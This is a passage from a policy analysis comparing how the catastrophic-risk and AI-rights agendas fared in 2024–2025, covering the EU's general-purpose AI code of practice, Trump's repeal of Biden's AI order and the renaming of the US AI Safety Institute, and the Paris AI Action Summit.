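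An institution could plausibly displace work on present harms without anyone becoming less concerned about them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and whose concerns enter political discussions. They want "AI safety" to cover all work on reducing harm from AI, including bias and privacy, but they find that people in the field often use the term only for catastrophic risks from future systems. A government that sets up an AI safety institute with this narrower meaning in mind will hire specialists in biological weapons and cyber attacks. It may never invite specialists in discrimination, even if the minister and most voters think discrimination matters. Something like this may explain Britain's decision in 2025 to drop bias from the topics its institute studies.

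In 2024 and 2025, the EU published several drafts of a document that both groups of advocates wanted to fill with their own priorities. Such a document is the best place to look for signs that one agenda displaced the other.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it leaves the details to a code of practice. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signing gives them a fairly simple way to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine independent experts as its chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who is among the best-known people warning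 of catastrophic risk.

Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025. The chapter's list of systemic risks changed each time. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compared all four versions for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second divided the risks into two tiers. The upper tier included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, while fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security were among the "additional risks for consideration". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives a slightly different history, in which early drafts treated infringements of fundamental rights as a core systemic risk and the third draft demoted them.

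By March 2025, assessing risks to rights was optional. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a company had to define levels of severity for every risk on the main list, including a level it would treat as unacceptable. It had to consider an optional risk only if that risk was reasonably foreseeable, and to assess it further only if it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had identified. CDT thought the draft actively discouraged companies from assessing risks to rights.

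Sixteen organisations and individuals protested in a letter to the European Commission, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the children's rights group 5Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. They were also worried about child sexual abuse material, which the draft had also made optional to address. In the letter, they respond to three reasons the drafters had given for the change.

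The drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible, so they built on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal seriously with human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. This is a strong reply, because a code based on the companies' own lists of risks will also omit whatever the companies prefer to leave out.

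The drafters also argued that risks to rights appear more clearly in finished products, so the businesses that build products on a model should deal with them, and that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws handled these risks better. CDT reviewed each of those laws and found large gaps. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no such assessment. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover every product built on a general-purpose model. Where they apply, the maker of the product must manage only the risks it can reduce through its own design or by giving better technical information, and it usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

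The drafters' legal reason is harder to dismiss. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas models much weaker than the latest ones can also discriminate. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and an introductory passage of the Act mentions bias and discrimination. The signatories could also cite a cross-party letter in which legislators who had negotiated the Act rejected the drafters' reading. CDT argued that some discrimination grows with a model's capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. The Act's wording partly supports both readings, so the drafters had a choice.

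### What the final version requires

The final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, drops the optional list. Every company that signs must assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

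A company must also list other risks that its model could pose, taking into account public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives non-discrimination and privacy as examples. The company then decides which of these other risks are systemic. To qualify, a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, among other conditions.

Suppose a company's new model ranks job applicants with Turkish names below equally qualified applicants with German names. The company has to put discrimination on its first list. It then notices that its models from three years ago did the same, concludes that the problem is not specific to the most advanced models, and takes discrimination off the list. It then doesn't have to decide, before releasing the model, how much discrimination would be too much. But if the company believes that its model would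 not help someone make a nerve agent, it still has to carry out the assessment and report its reasons to the EU's AI Office.

Rights advocates therefore regained some of what they had lost by March, but their agenda did not end up equal to the catastrophic-risk agenda. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the two tiers and called the final code an acceptable compromise. They also asked the AI Office to add risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, in a future revision.

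The two agendas competed for space in this text, and the catastrophic-risk agenda got most of it, but it is much less clear that their advocates were competing. The chairs chose to demote rights, partly on legal grounds. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work largely on the risks of advanced AI, might have gained from that choice, but they signed the letter against it. Torchio and Goodger, who wanted discrimination on the list, thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute.

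The drafters could have listed eight compulsory risks instead of four. The limit seems to have come largely from the companies, which opposed strict measures on both copyright and risk and repeatedly said they might not sign. US officials pressed the EU as well. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the code so that more companies would accept it. This pressure also hurt the catastrophic-risk agenda. The final version dropped protection for whistleblowers, which matters to people who worry about what happens inside AI laboratories before a model's release. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel to help fill the gap.

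### What displacement can explain

Displacement explains how the two agendas divided the available room better than it explains why there was so little of it. It roughly fits the code of practice, where four large-scale risks kept their guaranteed place while discrimination lost its own, and it also fits Britain. It does not fit the United States, where both agendas lost ground in 2025 and neither camp gained what the other lost.

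The fragility of voluntary arrangements explains part of the American case. But the argument must also assume that, without the talk of extinction, the same attention would have produced a law on present harms strong enough to survive. The AI Now Institute describes a Congress that made almost no progress of any kind on AI, which gives little reason to believe this. Catastrophic-risk bills did not take the place of such a law, because Congress did not pass them either.

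## The change of government in the United States and the repeal of Biden's order

Most federal safeguards in both agendas depended on Biden's executive order. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, within about two months of the order's signing, Donald Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024).

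### From the platform to the repeal

The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its election platform of 8 July 2024, saying that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The complaint about innovation applies to both agendas because it is an objection to regulation in general. The complaint about left-wing ideas applies mainly to the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights. The platform contains nothing about testing models for biological or cyber dangers.

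Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI. To explain the revocations, he attacked diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

Three days later, he issued an order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Besides ordering the review of agencies' earlier work, he gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for American dominance in AI and the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. He also said that American AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

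The fact sheet for this second order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), lists the burden on companies as the first reason for the repeal and mentions ideological bias only later. It also attributes the repeal to the second order, although Trump confirmed to Congress in March that the first order had made it, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Eric Gastfriend, the executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the January order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy. He said agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies, according to Fortune (2025).

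### New instructions and a new name

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that does research and writes technical standards but does not regulate. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires still on probation, and in February 2025 the administration targeted them in its mass firings of probationary employees across the government, Axios (2025) reported. Yet Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing, Fortune (2025) noted. In the end, the institute narrowly escaped major cuts.

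In March NIST rewrote its instructions to the scientists who worked with the institute. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* "AI safety" was the catastrophic-risk camp's name for its field, and the other two terms came from the rights camp. Genevieve Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, rejected the idea that bias in AI is a matter of ideology and noted that the new wording echoed Trump's January order.

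Lutnick announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the centre would continue to make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also resist foreign governments' regulation of American technology. FedScoop judged that its main role was largely unchanged. The word "safety" may have been dropped only at the last moment, since five days earlier Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a new name that kept it.

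The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. According to Kraus, the plan recommends deleting references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use. The plan also directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order against "woke AI", requiring agencies to buy only language models that met the government's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

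In 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that had worked with the institute, and said the consortium would focus on innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). At the same time, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

### What each agenda lost and kept

| Federal measure | Agenda | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
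| Companies' duty to report on the training and testing of their most powerful models | Catastrophic-risk | Ended with Biden's order |
| Government testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Catastrophic-risk | Continued at CAISI, still voluntary for companies |
| Instructions to agencies on AI discrimination in justice, benefits, hiring and housing | Rights | Ended with Biden's order |
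| Safeguards for the government's own high-stakes uses of AI | Mostly rights | Continued in part, in revised memos |
| Action against discrimination that nobody intended | Rights | Trump told agencies to give it low priority |
| Guidance on DEI and misinformation in NIST's risk framework | Rights | The Action Plan recommended deleting it |

The safeguards on the government's own use of AI were the most surprising part of Biden's policy to survive. Under Biden, memos from the budget office required agencies to set up guardrails where they used AI in matters such as public benefits (Defense One, 2024). In January 2025, Trump asked for these memos to be revised, while telling officials that they could rescind other policies outright. His administration issued the replacements in April. According to the German Marshall Fund, agencies still had to plan for compliance, keep humans in charge and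 manage the risks of "high-impact AI", in language that partly mirrors Biden's. So people whose disability benefits depend on an agency's software kept some protection, even though Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy.

The rights agenda lost more through an order that was not mainly about AI. On 23 April 2025, in Executive Order 14281, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, under which a practice can be illegal if it harms one group much more than another without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. These rules matter a great deal for AI. For example, a bank's software might learn from old loans that people from certain neighbourhoods repay less often, and then reject most applicants from a mainly black part of the city, even if the bank never gave it anyone's race. A lawyer would probably fail to prove that someone intended to discriminate,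 but could still argue disparate impact. The order did not change the statutes, so private plaintiffs could still sue where the law allowed it, but they lost the federal government's help.

Some protections for people had a stronger legal basis than the order. Biden's health department had issued a final rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. The repeal of the order did not cancel this rule, because officials need a formal procedure to withdraw a final rule. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The bill had sponsors from both parties and the support of the First Lady. Many people in the rights camp work on such abuse, but the Act does not address race or DEI.

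The catastrophic-risk agenda lost its main compulsory measure and its name but kept its testing programme, while the administration attacked much of the rights agenda for its content. This difference matters in judging whether one agenda harmed the other.

### The association argument

Some people had feared this kind of damage well before the election. In March 2024, Reed Albergotti reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) on a panel at the committee that advises the White House on AI, where experts discussed what "AI safety" should include. One worry was that the term now covered political subjects such as content moderation as well as unpolitical ones such as bioweapons, and so risked becoming synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". The AI Safety Institute's remit already ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. Albergotti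 compared this to putting the workplace safety agency in charge of discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that the confusion might be deliberate. He guessed that people who work on AI bias wanted to broaden every term for preventing extinction in order to stop those efforts. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed this, saying that researchers and company teams had always defined safety broadly and that Britain's institute had tried to narrow it. She also said that issues such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers had some support in both parties.

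The public came to link the two agendas even though many of their advocates were on bad terms. Officials had put both into the same order and the same institute. An alliance between the advocates might have strengthened the link.

In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (November 2024), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, accused Biden's officials of using every policy to advance all their other priorities. His main example was NIST's risk framework, which advises companies to consult environmental groups and affected communities, among others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. The framework was voluntary, but several state bills cited it, some as a minimum standard. Ball thought this approach had turned so many Republicans against AI safety that some wanted to close the institute.

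Ball nevertheless believed that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take the gravest risks seriously. Trump had expressed worries about AI himself, and his ally Elon Musk had almost certainly told him of the dangers. Ball imagined a Republican government hiring good technical staff to study major risks with the leading companies. He stressed that this was an opportunity, not a prediction, and the safety camp would have to form narrow alliances on specific issues to take it. Ball later joined the Trump White House and helped to write the Action Plan, and CAISI's work on frontier models looks rather like what he had hoped for. But he regarded catastrophic risk as mostly theoretical and no reason for strict regulation soon, so even his hopeful scenario left little room for compulsory rules.

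Anton Leicht was more pessimistic in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of February 2025. He thought politicians now saw AI safety as a form of Biden-era technology regulation. An aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047, and a Republican who had heard the same proposal from Democrats the year before would distrust it even if an advocate rephrased it cleverly. Leicht also noted that Democrats did little to protect the institute. AI safety was close enough to the Democratic Party to suffer retaliation, but too distant for the party to fight for it. He advised the safety camp to consider distancing itself from the broad AI bills that people often confused with its own.

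Conservative campaigners treated the institute as part of a censorship programme. *ADF asks Commerce Dept if Biden admin pressured AI developers* reports that lawyers at the Alliance Defending Freedom requested the institute's records containing words such as "misinformation" and "bias". *Initiative #7* (2025), by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America, lists Biden's AI order among 57 "censorship initiatives" and complains that Trump renamed the institute instead of dismantling it.

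### How much the association explains

Ted Cruz's accusation of April 2025, which Kraus uses to illustrate Republican suspicion of AI safety, is weaker evidence than it first appears. Its target was the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on privacy and supported state laws against biased AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz complained about a Texas bill that the group had helped create, whose original text made developers liable for algorithmic discrimination. He was attacking the rights agenda itself, and no catastrophic-risk group suffered for being associated with it.

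Cruz's full letter comes closer to supporting the association argument. He wrote that NIST's consortium had tasked its members with promoting AI "fairness", and that the real aim was a framework for policing speech (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He also demanded all the group's documents about the AI Safety Institute since February 2024, which brought a body that tests whether models can help with weapons into an inquiry about DEI.

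Cruz objected to much more than DEI. At a hearing in the spring of 2025 he spoke against audits, risk assessments and certification, and called standards a "code word for regulation", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He described government guidance as "something out of Orwell". He had already objected, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, that Biden's officials were working with Britain on evaluating AI models without explicit instructions from Congress. Even if the catastrophic-risk camp had never shared language or documents with the rights camp, it would still have asked for audits and evaluations, and Cruz would still have opposed it.

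People close to Trump had similar views. Fortune (2024) reported during the campaign that JD Vance, who became vice-president, had ties to Silicon Valley investors who wanted less AI regulation. He had told a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help only the established companies. Musk is the main exception. He had backed both the 2023 pause letter and SB 1047 while attacking "woke AI", as we would expect if the association argument is right. The repeal ended the reporting duty despite his presence.

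The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025) argues that officials who talked of deregulation were targeting diversity rules, not engineering safety. It holds that Trump rescinded the order because of its DEI provisions and was likely to restore some of the rest. The testing at CAISI and the revised memos partly support this view. But if diversity had been the only objection, Trump could have cut the civil rights part and kept the reporting duty, or restored the duty in one of his later orders in 2025. He did neither because he also objected to burdensome requirements on companies, which his own fact sheet condemns before it mentions bias.

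Trump's list of 78 revocations included Biden orders on prescription drug prices, organised crime and who takes charge of the Treasury if its leaders are absent. None of these had much to do with DEI, so an order on catastrophic risk alone would not have been safe just because it left out civil rights. Its repeal would not have been certain either. The list omitted the order on AI data centres that Biden had signed six days earlier, which suggests that Trump's staff could leave an AI policy in place for a while when it suited their aims.

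The order was also vulnerable because no Republican had voted for it. Adam Thierer, who had proposed the pause on state AI laws, called the platform's promise an unsurprising backlash and thought the White House should not have tried to make AI law by decree, according to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. The AI Safety Institute had broader support. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, praised NIST's AI services in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, and companies liked having an official body to work with. The institute survived even though its remit was as broad as the order's and Cruz called it radical. Support from Republicans and industry seems to have mattered more than avoiding the rights agenda.

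Association therefore explains some of the language of the retreat, and probably the institute's narrower remit. It explains the repeal less well, because general hostility to regulation and to Biden's policies was enough on its own.

### The repeal as a settled decision

The repeal of Biden's order was already settled when Trump took office. He had been promising it for 13 months and could carry it out with a signature, so there was no committee to lobby and no wavering senator like Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind led to the defeat of the ban on state AI laws.

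A coalition would have had to act earlier, either to keep the repeal promise out of the platform or to help defeat Trump. Rights groups had little influence in his campaign, and a joint appeal from both camps would have seemed to confirm the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas. As for the election, Fortune noted in July 2024 that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. Leicht similarly argues that people tell pollsters they favour safety rules but do not rank safety among their priorities.

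The catastrophic-risk camp might have done slightly better alone than in an alliance with civil rights organisations. It could have asked Trump's advisers to keep the reporting duty on national security grounds, much as Lutnick later justified CAISI's tests. The appeal would have had only a small chance of success because the advisers firmly opposed burdens on companies, and an alliance with civil rights organisations would have reduced that chance.

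### The law that did not pass in 2024

A statute was a more realistic goal, and the best candidate was the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law and let it write voluntary standards. Its sponsors included Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. In her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), Blackburn promoted it as a way to keep America ahead in AI. More than 45 technology organisations, companies and AI safety advocates urged Congress to pass it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the supporters.

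Axios (2024) reported that Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments before the vote, including one that would have replaced the whole bill. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, with several of his changes. One would require the president to forbid federal agencies to issue rules or guidance that call for AI to be "designed in an equitable way", according to Transformer. Critics quoted by IT Brew (2024) thought this amendment destroyed the bill and aimed to undo the protections in Biden's order. Cruz still objected to the bill, complaining at the same meeting that it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", according to MeriTalk.

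The amendment set the two agendas against each other much more sharply than any open letter had. A group that cared only about catastrophic risk could have accepted it, because the institute would still have tested models for dangerous capabilities. For a civil rights group, a ban on federal guidance about fairness would have been far worse than no bill. In a firm alliance, the safety groups would have had to reject Cruz's terms and hope that the Senate removed them later, which could have lost them the votes they needed. This is the most plausible form of the association argument, although it concerns a bill that might have saved something, not the repeal.

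The bill never reached that choice. The committee had approved it just before the August recess of an election year, and Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called it unlikely to pass before the new Congress unless Senate leaders attached it to a bill that had to pass by the end of the year. In December, industry groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were still asking Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent. Cantwell said the following spring that her AI bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the new Congress.

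The rivalry probably does not explain why the legislation failed. The companies that usually blocked AI laws wanted this one and still could not get it passed. A joint campaign by the advocates might have led a few more Democrats to push for including it in a year-end bill, but it would not have given the Senate more time or overcome Cruz's objections to the institute.

The law would not have saved much either. It would have made the institute harder to abolish, but Trump kept the institute anyway, and his appointees would still have chosen its priorities within the law's limits. The bill neither required companies to report on their models nor protected people from biased decisions. A stronger bill that also cleared the committee, the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, had supporters in both parties and would have created a certification system. Both camps had reasons to want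 certification, which resembles the audits that Arnold and Toner proposed, so this bill is the best candidate for something the camps lost by being divided. But it too needed 60 votes in the Senate and then a majority in a Republican House, whose own AI task force was about to recommend relying mainly on existing laws.

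## The Paris summit and the race between countries

More than a thousand people met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, for the third in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley. The French had chosen the summit's name and most of its themes by the summer of 2024, before the American election, so those choices were not a result of Trump's return.

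### How the French built the summit

Participants at Bletchley already knew that South Korea would host the next summit and France the one after that, according to *After the Summit* (2023). President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, to prepare the French summit. In July 2024 she explained on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) why France had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the title. She said that "Safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and stops people from "being on the front foot", while "Action" would show the public that governments were not "just meeting to meet". She wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, though the summit would review the existing ones. Her main goal was "public interest AI", meaning help with computing power, data and training for countries that have little AI industry of their own.

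The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 700 people took part in the working groups. Most of what AI rights and catastrophic-risk advocates wanted addressed fell under one track, trust in AI, which covered malicious use and companies' safety commitments as well as disinformation, ethics and discrimination.

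Catastrophic risk got less attention in Paris than even this plan suggested. Bouverot opened the summit by saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. About 100 scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had just finished the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's risks that governments had commissioned after Bletchley. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the organisers moved it to a side event in a back room.

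The companies' promises from Seoul also received little attention. Their safety frameworks were due in time for Paris, and the press kit said that the summit would review such commitments, but Campos and Touzet found no follow-up in the programme. Many of the companies had kept their promises, but none of them presented a framework at the summit and they used the stage to show new products instead, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some organisations hastily arranged their own safety sessions in hotels around the city.

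The investment announcements received far more publicity. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. He promised to build as quickly as France had restored Notre-Dame after its fire (Hallam, 2025, *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced a €200 billion plan, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

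### The statement and the two refusals

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. They said AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also launched a platform for public interest AI and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The statement does not require governments or companies to act on dangerous or unfair systems. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) noted complaints that it lacked specifics and could not be enforced.

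On catastrophic risk, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. On rights, they endorsed AI based on human rights and listed gender equality and consumer protection among the subjects for "a global reflection". They did not use the words "discrimination", "bias" or "surveillance".

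The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusion, diversity and the environment. Campos and Touzet read Britain's refusal as a sign that it was willing to defend the work begun at Bletchley. The refusal also spared Britain from siding with France against Washington, so it is weak evidence of a commitment to safety, though their reading may be right.

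In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher from the catastrophic-risk camp, cites a Times report that the United States did not want the statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text leaves out existential risk but refers several times to the environment and the UN, so France evidently did not write it to please Washington. American pressure may have helped to keep existential risk out, but Bouverot had little wish to include it.

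No wording could easily have satisfied both Britain and the United States, the two countries that refused to sign. Britain wanted more on security, and the United States wanted less on inclusion. A text that fully served both the rights and catastrophic-risk agendas might have gained Britain's signature but would have driven the United States further away.

### Two disappointed camps

When Transformer published a leaked draft of the statement a few days before the summit, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The final version was identical. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and his institute urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

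Kak and Myers West, the co-executive directors of the AI Now Institute, had much less interest in continuing what Bletchley had begun, but they were also unhappy with the summit. They attended as delegates and supported the French plan for a public interest alternative to the big technology companies, but feared that the "false urgency" of an arms race would overwhelm it. In their view, the discussions about work offered retraining when workers needed a real say in how employers use AI, and the discussions about climate treated AI as a tool for sustainability and paid too little attention to the energy and resources it consumes. They also objected to the prominence of military AI.

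Labour leaders had similar worries. Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, prepared a speech saying that an inclusive transition was "possible but far from guaranteed". The critics of Bletchley gained some things from the wider programme, including a new foundation, Current AI, and a coalition on AI's environmental impact. But Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found that many of their earlier concerns remained, such as the lack of mandatory safety commitments for companies and of wider public participation.

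Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the same observation, though he was mainly concerned with extreme risks. He noticed that discussion of current harms, "requiring no flights of fancy", was also muted. CSIS points to a similar change in Macron's language. When Macron described a European model for AI, he spoke of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children, but left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

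The two camps did not blame each other for this result. Tegmark and Russell wanted governments to control a dangerous technology, while Kak and Myers West wanted the public to have power over an industry, but all four complained about governments that put the race first.

### An essay that welcomed the defeat

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was pleased with the summit's outcome. His article *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), published two weeks later, took up Tegmark's image of the guillotine and argued that the summit offered a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all". He wrote that politicians had been embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but also afraid to dismiss them, so they had adopted "AI safety" as a vague term covering both those fears and more practical dangers. He thought the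 fears had always distracted people from urgent risks. He even regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the statement, because their signatures would have confirmed that the existential-risk agenda had been defeated.

The essay is direct evidence that the rivalry continued in February 2025. Someone who wanted AI companies to face more scrutiny welcomed the defeat of others who wanted the same, at a summit that had done little for either group. If many rights advocates reacted this way, the catastrophic-risk camp could hardly have expected their help.

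But MacCarthy does not represent the rights camp well. His list of urgent risks is chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and cyber attacks, most of which belong to the catastrophic-risk agenda. He also praised the British and American institutes for testing models for such dangers. He wanted to discard one part of that agenda, the fear that AI might escape human control. He published the essay after the summit, so it cannot have influenced the organisers.

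MacCarthy also wrote that it would be "unfortunate" if governments downgraded bias along with existential risk. He thought institutes should test the models themselves for bias and not leave the problem to the businesses that use them. Rights groups would soon argue the same about the EU's code of practice. His worry was justified, because days after the summit Britain renamed its institute and said it would not focus on bias. MacCarthy had approved of the new name because he thought it described the institute's real work better. He had hoped governments would drop existential risk, the most speculative concern of the catastrophic-risk camp, and keep bias, the central concern of the rights camp, but a government that wanted to concentrate on security had little reason to keep either.

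### What France wanted before Trump's election

In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Kraus reports that the three governments argued in a joint paper for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". The resistance almost sank the Act, according to Pouget's *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024). *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) recounts that France pressed for amendments and voted for the law in the end.

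Transformer complained that participants at the summit had to sit through endless promotion of Mistral, the start-up that the Act had supposedly threatened, and of other French companies. Commercial interest and national pride are hard to separate here, because Mistral was France's best hope of having a leading AI company.

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government body co-chaired by Bouverot, explained the wider thinking in *AI* (March 2024), which has a chapter on "dedemonizing" the technology. The commission wrote that no existing AI threatens humanity and that such prospects call for vigilance but "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach". It also said that at Bletchley, where talk of existential risk had prevailed, France had promoted a view that gave weight to AI's benefits.

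The same report contains an early plan for the summit. The commission wanted a new system of global governance and progress in four other areas: AI for the common good, an open and innovative industry, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. These five goals match the summit's five tracks in February 2025 almost exactly. The commission finished the plan about eight months before Trump's election and ten months before DeepSeek's model caused alarm, so neither event can explain the summit's basic design.

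Pouget, writing in July 2024, thought French policy was partly a response to American power. The commission suspected that talk of extreme risk was helping to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI in dominant, mostly American companies. It objected to a US rule that made American providers of computing power report when foreigners used it to train powerful models, because it thought the rule could slow foreign competitors and help the United States spy on them. Macron had long wanted Europe to follow a "third way" between Washington and Beijing, and models that anyone could download and adapt, such as Mistral's, suited that aim.

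This resembles the association argument. Republicans in Washington distrusted catastrophic-risk policy because it seemed to belong to the American left, while officials in Paris distrusted it because it seemed to serve American companies. Keeping a distance from civil rights groups would not have reduced the French suspicion.

### What Vance and DeepSeek added

The summit still changed after the American election, mostly in tone. JD Vance, on his first foreign trip as vice-president, told the leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". According to CSIS, he attacked the EU's privacy law as a burden on small companies and its Digital Services Act as a tool of censorship. He said the United States would work with partners but not with authoritarian governments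 that use AI for surveillance and propaganda, an apparent reference to China. Vance left without hearing von der Leyen, who spoke next.

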